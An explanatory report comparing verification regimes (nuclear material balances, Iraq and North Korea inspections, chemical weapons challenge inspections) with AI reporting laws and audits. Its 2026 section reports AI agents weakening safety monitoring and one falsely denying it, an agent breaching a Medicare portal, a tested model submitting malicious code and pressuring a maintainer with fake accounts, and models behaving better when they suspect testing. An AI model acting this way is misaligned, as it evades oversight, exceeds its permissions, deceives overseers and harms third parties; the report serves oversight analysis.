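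Russia still disputes who is to blame. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September that Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government and wanted verifiable evidence, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has a motive to blame its predecessor, but that is much more reason to doubt its testimony and documents than to doubt the evidence from bombs that the inspectors found and examined themselves. Russia has not offered another account of how the bombs got there.

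Like Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, Syria had filed a false declaration. For a decade, the assessment team's questions correctly pointed to this, but they did not reveal where the missing weapons were. The sites opened only after the government changed, and even full cooperation hasn't recovered everything. In January the inspectors visited locations around Aleppo, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one that had been reported to them. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The foreign minister has also warned of land mines and of records that the old government hid or destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

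### Late reports on virus experiments

American auditors have found a more ordinary failure in publicly funded virus research, where the laboratory reported late and the agency did not notice. In January 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published an audit of three National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, worth about $8 million in total, to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. EcoHealth had passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China for work on bat coronaviruses.

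NIH had decided that EcoHealth's work did not need the government's special review for dangerous pathogens, but it added a condition to the grant as a precaution. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with that virus and tell NIH. The inspector general found that NIH learned of growth above that level only from a yearly progress report, which arrived almost two years late. NIH had not followed up on the overdue report.

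EcoHealth disputed this account. It said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file on time, and that it had already described the relevant results in its previous yearly report without objection from NIH. Whether EcoHealth broke the growth condition therefore depends partly on how the measurements are interpreted, but the two-year gap is clear from the dates alone.

NIH asked for the original notebooks and files from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but EcoHealth Alliance could not obtain them, so the auditors could not check the paperwork against them. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services barred the institute from American federal funding for ten years for refusing to provide the records, but the contents of the notebooks remained unknown.

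An audit can fail because nobody kept the records it needs. In June 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general could not fully answer Congress's question about how much defence money had gone to laboratories in China and elsewhere for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The department did not track its spending in enough detail once a grantee passed money on to somebody else. Auditors under the 2026 policy on gain-of-function research will have the same difficulty if an institution doesn't record enough about an experiment.

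### What AI developers must report

AI developers now have legal duties to report as well. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, sets deadlines for these incident reports, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It also asks developers to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

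The Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. Under the act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if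 someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the usual deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. In California, neither the emergency services office nor the attorney general has inspectors who visit developers, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. When a company publishes a report on a new model, it must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that none were.

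Under both the European and Californian systems, the developer first decides whether an event counts as an incident. California's definition includes deaths and injuries from a loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether it shows such a risk. The state keeps incident reports out of public records, so outsiders can't see which events a company counts as incidents.

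### What came out in 2026

OpenAI has published more about its failures than these laws clearly require. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Like other admissions, these reports are good evidence that the incidents happened but much weaker evidence of how many there were. Nobody outside the company has checked the list against its internal logs, the way the engineers in Gujarat checked the chimneys.

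In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the trade publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Probably neither reporting law applied, because most of California's definition requires death or injury, which did not occur, and the European act concerns harm in Europe. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in both laws and still take three months to tell a government that its system had been breached.

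On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. California's law probably did not require a report if the behaviour was benign but may well have required one otherwise, and OpenAI itself decides which reading to act on. The false denial also shows why a developer should check an agent's own account against the activity logs, as it would an employee's.

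Outside testers have found things that a developer's own tests missed or did not try. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Ordinary customers don't get the model without safeguards, so a test like this shows what a model may do if they fail but gives little evidence of how often that happens in normal use.

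When the institute replayed the scenario with an added statement that the target was a real and unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

Outside testers also depend on what the company's staff tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking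 to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI told reporters that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that shares trade secrets with an evaluator can fairly claim the right to decide who passes on what, and the evaluator benefits from knowing that the company authorised the information it receives. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now tell METR less. California's law protects staff who take certain concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators.

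### What an auditor of AI developers could catch

Omissions are easy to find if a second record exists. An auditor could compare a company's internal incident tracker with the reports it filed, and ask about every entry missing from the reports. Late reports are even easier to find, because trackers and emails are dated. If an auditor had been reading OpenAI's tracker in July, they would presumably have seen the Medicare breach there.

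False figures just under a limit would be harder to catch in AI training than they were in Gujarat. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 5 per cent below California's threshold. The figure may be false, or the company may have deliberately stopped there, which is lawful. An auditor cannot tell which if their own estimate, based on chips and running time, could be wrong by 20 per cent either way. The auditor also cannot look for a suspicious cluster of figures, because only a handful of companies train models on that scale, whereas Duflo and colleagues had hundreds of plants.

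An audit of a company's records will miss work that never entered them. Inspecting only the 26 locations Syria declared would have covered about a fifth of the places the OPCW now thinks may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program. An AI company could similarly run experiments on chips that a subsidiary rents abroad and leave those experiments out of the records at headquarters.

The other large gap is that auditors depend on the companies they audit, and not only for money. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But it still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and their staff to explain what it is looking at. An evaluator that expects to ask for access again next year has some reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody has suggested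 doing so. Some proposals would weaken that incentive by placing auditors inside the companies with a legal right to information.

A regulator could also adopt Gujarat's approach by charging developers a levy, paying evaluators from the proceeds and deciding which developer each one tests. Random assignment would help less than it did among Gujarat's dozens of audit firms, because so few organisations can test the most advanced models that the same evaluators would repeatedly be assigned to the same developers. Back-checks should work better on models than on chimneys, because a second team can repeat a test months later on an identical copy, as long as the developer has kept one and the team can confirm that it is the right one.

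## Checking a declaration against physical evidence

The engineers in Gujarat tested an auditor's figure by repeating a single measurement. Nuclear inspectors can also test a whole set of figures at once, because plutonium that enters a plant must either leave or still be there. Inspectors in North Korea and Iraq used versions of this reasoning to show that official declarations were false, although they remained much less certain what each country was hiding.

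### The material balance

The IAEA calls any gap in a plant's material balance "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

*MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The closing stock is the amount staff find when they count and measure. At a site that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* treats any other result as a problem to investigate. A plant that processes powders and liquids will nearly always have a nonzero MUF, because scales and chemical analyses are never exact and some material sticks to the pipes.

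Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 795 and measures 42 at the end. It should have 45, so 3 kilograms are missing. If the measurement errors combine to a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, an honest plant would show a shortfall of that size or more about 7 per cent of the time. The inspectors might ask questions, but they couldn't accuse anyone of theft.

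Whether an error of 2 kilograms matters depends on how much a violator needs. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear weapon, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plutonium figure may be too high, since the US government has disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough for a weapon, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

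Suppose the agency sets its alarm at the shortfall that an honest plant would exceed by chance 5 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, the alarm level is 3.3 kilograms, and a theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 99 times in 100. With a standard deviation of 8 kilograms, or 1 per cent of the year's receipts, the alarm level rises to about 13 kilograms, and the same theft would set it off only about one time in four. A plant ten times as large needs measurements ten times as precise, relative to the amount it handles, to keep the same odds. Closing the accounts every month helps because less material passes through in each period, but a thief can respond by taking a little each month.

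These calculations assume honest figures, and the plant's operator supplies most of them. An operator who had removed 8 kilograms could record a closing stock 8 kilograms larger than the real one, and the balance would show nothing missing. Inspectors therefore measure some of the same items and compare their results with the operator's, as *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes. Some proposals for AI would apply similar accounting to chips, tracking computing work instead of kilograms of material.

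### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store. Suppose it holds *N* canisters, of which the operator has falsified *d*, and the inspectors check *n* at random. Any one false canister has a chance of 1 − *n/N* of escaping, so the chance that all *d* escape is about (1 − *n/N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they can solve for the number of checks:

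*n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))*

Suppose ten of 1,000 canisters are false and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent risk of missing all ten. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so they need 1,000 × 0.259, or about 259 checks. If only one canister is false, they need 950. The formula is a good approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that its result is never more than three checks above the exact number.

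| False canisters among 1,000 | Checks for a 5% risk of missing them all | Checks for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 800 |
| 10 | 259 | 149 |
| 100 | 30 | 16 |

Inspectors can expose the fraud by finding any one of ten false canisters, but if only one canister is false, they have to open 95 per cent of the store to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. If the store doubles in size, so does the number of canisters they have to open. A pollster, by contrast, needs about as many interviews in a large country as in a small one, because a poll estimates a percentage.

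The agency calculates *d* from the significant quantity. To collect 8 kilograms of plutonium, a cheat must empty ten canisters if each holds 0.8 kilograms, but only one if each holds 8. This assumes that the cheat empties as few canisters as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines that strategy for stores where the contents vary from one canister to the next. A cheat could instead take 1 per cent from every canister. Any sample would then include falsified canisters, but the inspectors would need instruments accurate enough to detect a missing 1 per cent. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks, which can reveal an empty canister, with a few slow and precise ones.

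A research ban is often closer to the case with one false canister. A weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium, but a banned experiment may leave behind only a single vial. The formula also assumes that the false item is on the list inspectors sample from.

### North Korea's plutonium

When a state accepts safeguards after its reactors have started running, inspectors have to rely on the state's own account of its past for their starting inventory of nuclear material. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. By then a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, had been running for about six years. A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel, and workers can extract the plutonium by dissolving the used fuel, a process called reprocessing.

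In its initial report, submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). Officials said they had extracted it from a few damaged fuel rods in a single reprocessing campaign in the spring of 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste from reprocessing. They also swabbed the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples, and by July the results no longer matched the declaration.

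One test used radioactive decay to date the reprocessing. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into another element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago it took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, about 9 per cent within two and about 14 per cent within three. Traces from a single campaign in 1990 should all have been the same age, but Albright reports that the samples pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

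Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in the plutonium it contains. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore have the same share, but North Korea's did not. In the IAEA (1993) statement to the UN Security Council, Director General Hans Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match". He said there ought to be some undeclared plutonium to go with the waste and some undeclared waste to go with the plutonium. The agency also calculated that the fuel had received more radiation than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had produced more plutonium.

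North Korea called the discrepancies a "deliberate fabrication". Its General Department of Atomic Energy said in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (1995) that the IAEA had used average figures for the reactor's fuel instead of calculating separately for the damaged rods. It also said that its scientists had poured solution from a small experiment in 1975 into the waste tank, which changed the composition of the waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies. But the solution in the tank can't explain why the glove boxes held traces from 1989 and 1991. North Korea also produced few operating records that might have supported its account.

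The samples were much stronger evidence that the declaration was false than of how much plutonium it left out. A few extra rods from an older research reactor would have added at most tens of grams. If workers had secretly replaced much of the main reactor's first load of fuel, the missing amount could have been several kilograms. Albright estimated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but he relied partly on intelligence. The IAEA said only that it could not tell whether grams or kilograms were missing.

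The amount of waste helped narrow this down. A few kilograms of plutonium would fit in a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Six kilograms would therefore leave about 1,200 cubic metres, roughly half an Olympic swimming pool. Satellite photographs showed two likely storage sites for the waste near the reprocessing plant. One was an outdoor site that had been covered with earth and planted with trees. The other was a building about 50 metres long. Early photographs showed two storeys, but workers later piled earth around the lower one, leaving only the upper one above ground.

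Two IAEA officials had visited the building in September 1992 and had seen only one storey containing military equipment. When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that both places were military and that the request drew on another country's intelligence. On 12 March 1993 it announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty, a decision it suspended in June. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the finding was based on the denial of access and information. The board did not find that North Korea had made a weapon.

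The agency lost a second source of evidence in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. Fuel in place since 1986 would have absorbed far more radiation than fuel loaded in 1989. The IAEA wanted to measure a sample of rods from known positions, about 300 of them according to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013). The positions mattered because radiation varies across a reactor, so a lightly irradiated rod might be a replacement or might have sat near the edge. North Korea unloaded the fuel much faster than expected and offered to let inspectors choose rods afterwards from the storage pond. By early June the IAEA could no longer measure rods from known positions, and its *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the situation irreversible. North Korea maintained that later measurements were still possible.

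North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons, so there is little doubt now that it wanted plutonium for them, but the amount it had separated by 1992 remains unknown. Inspectors have had no access to Yongbyon since April 2009, according to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. If they return, the old waste may still help. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulates how inspectors might use the waste's composition to work out the reactor's history. Buried waste could also be detected from outside through the antineutrinos it gives off. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) estimates that a one-tonne detector 25 metres from the waste of a whole reactor load would need to run for one to two years to detect it.

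### Iraq's growth medium

A state needs a lot of growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow microbes, to produce thousands of litres of bacteria. In Iraq, the amount of medium was easier to establish than the amount of bacteria.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq had done so. Iraq said that its only military work in biology had been basic research by ten people at one site, and that this work had ended in 1990.

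UNSCOM learned that an Iraqi government purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospital laboratories, which use it to diagnose infections. But according to a United Nations report of April 1995, Iraq's own figures showed that its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

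Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but the packaging didn't fit that account well. Hospitals normally buy medium, which spoils soon after opening, in packs of a kilogram or less, and these supplies came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The few types the agency had ordered suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin and did not include the ones hospitals use most. UNSCOM also found evidence of further large purchases in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying medium by the kilogram, including two types of which the purchasing agency had bought more than two tonnes a few months earlier.

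Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes unexplained. Iraq said it had sent that amount to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. None had gone to areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to use the 22 tonnes in storage to replace what was lost. Iraq then produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the medium, but later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

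Each of these details could have an innocent explanation, such as a badly run ministry buying the wrong thing, but it is much harder to believe that all of them do. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance of Iraq's equipment and growth medium, which strengthened its suspicion of a factory called Al Hakam, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq said the factory made animal feed. But the original design included costly air filters of a kind laboratories use to contain infectious material, and Iraq had falsified paperwork for a fermenter it bought for the site.

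The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials at least partly to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting any into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August.

Three days later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run much of the weapons effort, left for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), Iraq now said it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould.

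UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* credits the July admission to the commission's investigations, and Iraq made it five weeks before Kamel left. The evidence probably wasn't the only reason, because Iraq also badly wanted an end to economic sanctions and had offered to discuss biology if UNSCOM closed its other files. Iraq admitted to the weapons only after Kamel's departure, when it had to assume that he would talk. Inspectors could infer from the missing growth medium that Iraq had probably made something prohibited, but they could not calculate how many warheads it had filled.

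Once Iraq knew which total inspectors were checking, it could also invent figures to match. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production and consumption figures in its July 1995 draft to explain the missing 17 tonnes. In its final report, the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), the commission said it could not draw up a material balance for biology because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. According to the Commonwealth Institute, inspectors never verified what happened to about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium. An unexplained gap in old records does not prove that a stockpile exists, a distinction that mattered greatly in 2002 and 2003.

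UNSCOM also made the opposite mistake of believing false declarations. In June 1995 it told the Security Council it was confident it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraq had declared that it made the nerve agent VX only on a laboratory scale, in 1987 and 1988. Documents that inspectors obtained in August showed that the programme had run from at least May 1985 until December 1990, and the commission concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale. Some munitions that Iraq had listed as chemical turned out to have been biological, so the count of chemical munitions was wrong as well. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. The commission later acknowledged that it had generally based its favourable findings on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

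### Work outside the accounts

Before 1991 the IAEA regularly checked the declared fuel of Iraq's research reactors and reported none missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of it was close to the research under safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress. The accounts had balanced because the programme relied mostly on uranium that was never in them, so more accurate scales or a larger sample of the declared fuel would not have exposed the programme.

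The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration, meaning that its entries are right, and its completeness, meaning that nothing is missing. At first it concentrated on correctness. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency began Programme 93+2 in 1993 to get better at checking completeness, and the programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept an additional protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access.

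The agency also made much more use of environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any uranium or plutonium particles the cloth picks up. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium only to 5 per cent, a single particle enriched to 60 per cent is a reason to demand an explanation, even if the plant's accounts balance. The explanation may be innocent, since particles can arrive on second-hand equipment.

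Outdoor samples can cover a wider area. By 1995, IAEA teams in Iraq were relying on UN helicopters to collect water at points from Zakho, near the Turkish border, to the area around Basra in the far south. Such surveys can detect a secret plant that releases radioactive material, but they are little help in finding a small laboratory that filters its air or a team that designs a weapon on computers. A swipe from inside the building would be far more informative, if the state lets an inspector in to take it.

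## How inspectors gain access and what the inspected side may withhold

An inspector may take that swipe because the host state accepted an agreement in advance that allows it. Some agreements let inspectors visit only declared plants, on a fairly predictable schedule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments request an inspection of any building in any member state at 12 hours' notice, but none has done so.

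### Five kinds of access

The IAEA routinely inspects declared plants. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency normally gives a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a guide from the IAEA (2014) also covers unannounced visits. A state can't refuse a routine inspection, but it can refuse a particular inspector, because the model safeguards agreement, in a copy from the Federation of American Scientists, requires the agency to get the state's consent to the inspectors it assigns there.

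The same agreement protects industrial secrets. A state can keep its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, where inspectors may study them. It can also request a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step, according to the text reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves that step without watching the process.

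States that accept an additional protocol also grant the IAEA "complementary access", which it can use to look for undeclared nuclear material or resolve a question about a declaration. The agency usually gives 24 hours' notice, but only two hours for a building on a nuclear site that its inspectors are already visiting, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). It can also name any other location in the country to visit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors start by taking environmental samples there, and a state that can't let them in must try to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means. In March 2023, 141 states had a protocol in force (IAEA, 2023).

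The IAEA can request a special inspection when it judges that the state's information and the agency's routine visits are not enough. It requested one in North Korea in 1993 to examine the two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. If the IAEA's board decides that a step is "essential and urgent", the state must take it even while disputing the request. North Korea refused anyway, and the board could do little more than report North Korea to the Security Council.

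The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let each side station inspectors at the gate of one of the other's factories. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked departing trucks for banned SS-20 missiles, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. Votkinsk still lawfully built a longer-range missile, and by staying at the gate, the Americans could look for the banned missile without seeing how workers made the permitted one.

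| Access | Trigger | Notice | Reach | How the host can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection (nuclear) | IAEA schedule | A week or 24 hours, sometimes none | Agreed points in declared plants | Reject individual inspectors |
| Complementary access (nuclear) | A question, or a check for undeclared material | 24 hours, or 2 on a site already being visited | Any building on a nuclear site; samples elsewhere | Shield secrets; offer a neighbouring location |
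| Special inspection (nuclear) | IAEA finds its information inadequate | Set after consultation | Further information or places | Withhold agreement and risk a report to the Security Council |
| Challenge inspection (chemical) | Another member's request | 12 hours | Any place in the country | Shield secrets; no right of refusal |
| Gate monitoring (INF) | Permanent | None | Traffic leaving one factory | Keep inspectors outside the plant |

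### One challenge inspection, from request to report

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at the request of another party to the agreement. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) records a May 2002 meeting in Washington at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary one. In the scenario, the United States suspects an invented country of making nerve agent at Chamberlain, an undeclared chemical complex of about 700 acres. An American doctor has met a worker who said a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted telephone call, two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals, including a nerve-agent ingredient. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

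Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that wants another country inspected must send the OPCW's director-general a request naming the country, the site, the airport the inspectors will use, the suspected violation and the grounds for suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), so any 11 members can let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

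The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. In the exercise, the OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to the host country have ten seats each per day, so the last ten would arrive a day late.

At the airport, the host can dispute the boundary of the site. The treaty's verification annex gives the host 24 hours to propose a wider perimeter and 36 hours to bring the team there (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The two sides can then negotiate for 72 hours. The host must open an undeclared site like Chamberlain within 108 hours of the team's arrival. If it uses every permitted delay, it has five days from the notice to clean up.

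During those days the host has to record the vehicles leaving the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this procedure worthless as evidence. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits themselves and may take samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it. They can ask to look inside departing lorries but have no right to search people or private cars, so an employee could drive home with incriminating notebooks.

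Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more. Inspectors interview staff, compare production records with purchase orders and overtime sheets, and look for anything the plant's stated purpose doesn't explain. They can analyse only about five to seven samples on site. To have the results before leaving, they need to collect those samples within the first day and a half, at least 48 hours before the inspection ends.

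The team sends the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. It shows the host a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and completes it within 30. The final report covers what the inspectors found and how much access they got. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

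### Managed access

Throughout the visit, the host can use managed access, a set of rules that lets it shield secrets unrelated to compliance while inspectors still check whether it is complying. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit what a chemical analysis reveals, or let only one inspector into a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has shielded does not violate the ban, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. A British official told the workshop that, in four years of trial inspections at government sites, no building had been too sensitive for some form of access.

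Each of these protections can also hide a violation. At Chamberlain, the host lets the inspectors pick five rooms at random in a 15-room research laboratory. If the banned work is in one room, they have a one in three chance of choosing it. Random selection works better for a row of identical bunkers, because a violator would probably need several of them. Some of the experts thought the team should first have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then chosen five.

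Chemical analysis raises the same difficulty. In 2002 the OPCW used software that could hide results at five levels of secrecy. At the highest level, the chemist learned only whether the sample contained one of the most tightly controlled chemicals on the treaty's lists. The chemist couldn't see which one, judge how good the match was, or tell whether the machine was working properly. The software also didn't report unlisted chemicals, so inspectors who suspected a novel nerve agent would have had to send the sample to an outside laboratory. Tucker's report suggests running the full analysis in front of the host instead, although this would reveal more to the inspectors.

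### Why governments have never asked

No government requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

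An accuser takes several risks. It has to give grounds for its request, which may reveal an informant or an intercepted telephone line. The accused may respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own sites. And the inspectors may find nothing, even if the accusation is true. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure of a violation, and an inspection would expose half of real violations and never raise a false alarm. The inspectors will then find nothing 60 per cent of the time. The accused will call that result a vindication, although the accuser should still think a violation about 67 per cent likely.

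The experts at the 2002 workshop expected a violator to keep inspectors out of any building that held filled chemical munitions, so they wanted governments to stop judging inspections by whether they found a "smoking gun". An inspection could still reveal a pattern of discrepancies or a suspicious refusal.

Syria gave governments a strong reason to use the procedure, but none did. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that they feared the political risk, and notes that a badly executed investigation could have damaged the procedure. In 2013, the Executive Council had given them a stronger tool by telling OPCW staff to inspect any site that a member identified as part of Syria's programme. The Council could not stop such a visit, but no member ever used this right either. The OPCW relied instead on missions that the Syrian government agreed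 to, including the team that assessed Syria's declaration. Those missions could work only within limits that Syria, and later Russia, would support.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack on Douma, instead of launching air strikes. Syria might well have obstructed the inspectors, as it did in 2021 by refusing a visa to an OPCW expert. But other governments could then have considered either the inspectors' findings or a documented refusal by Syria.

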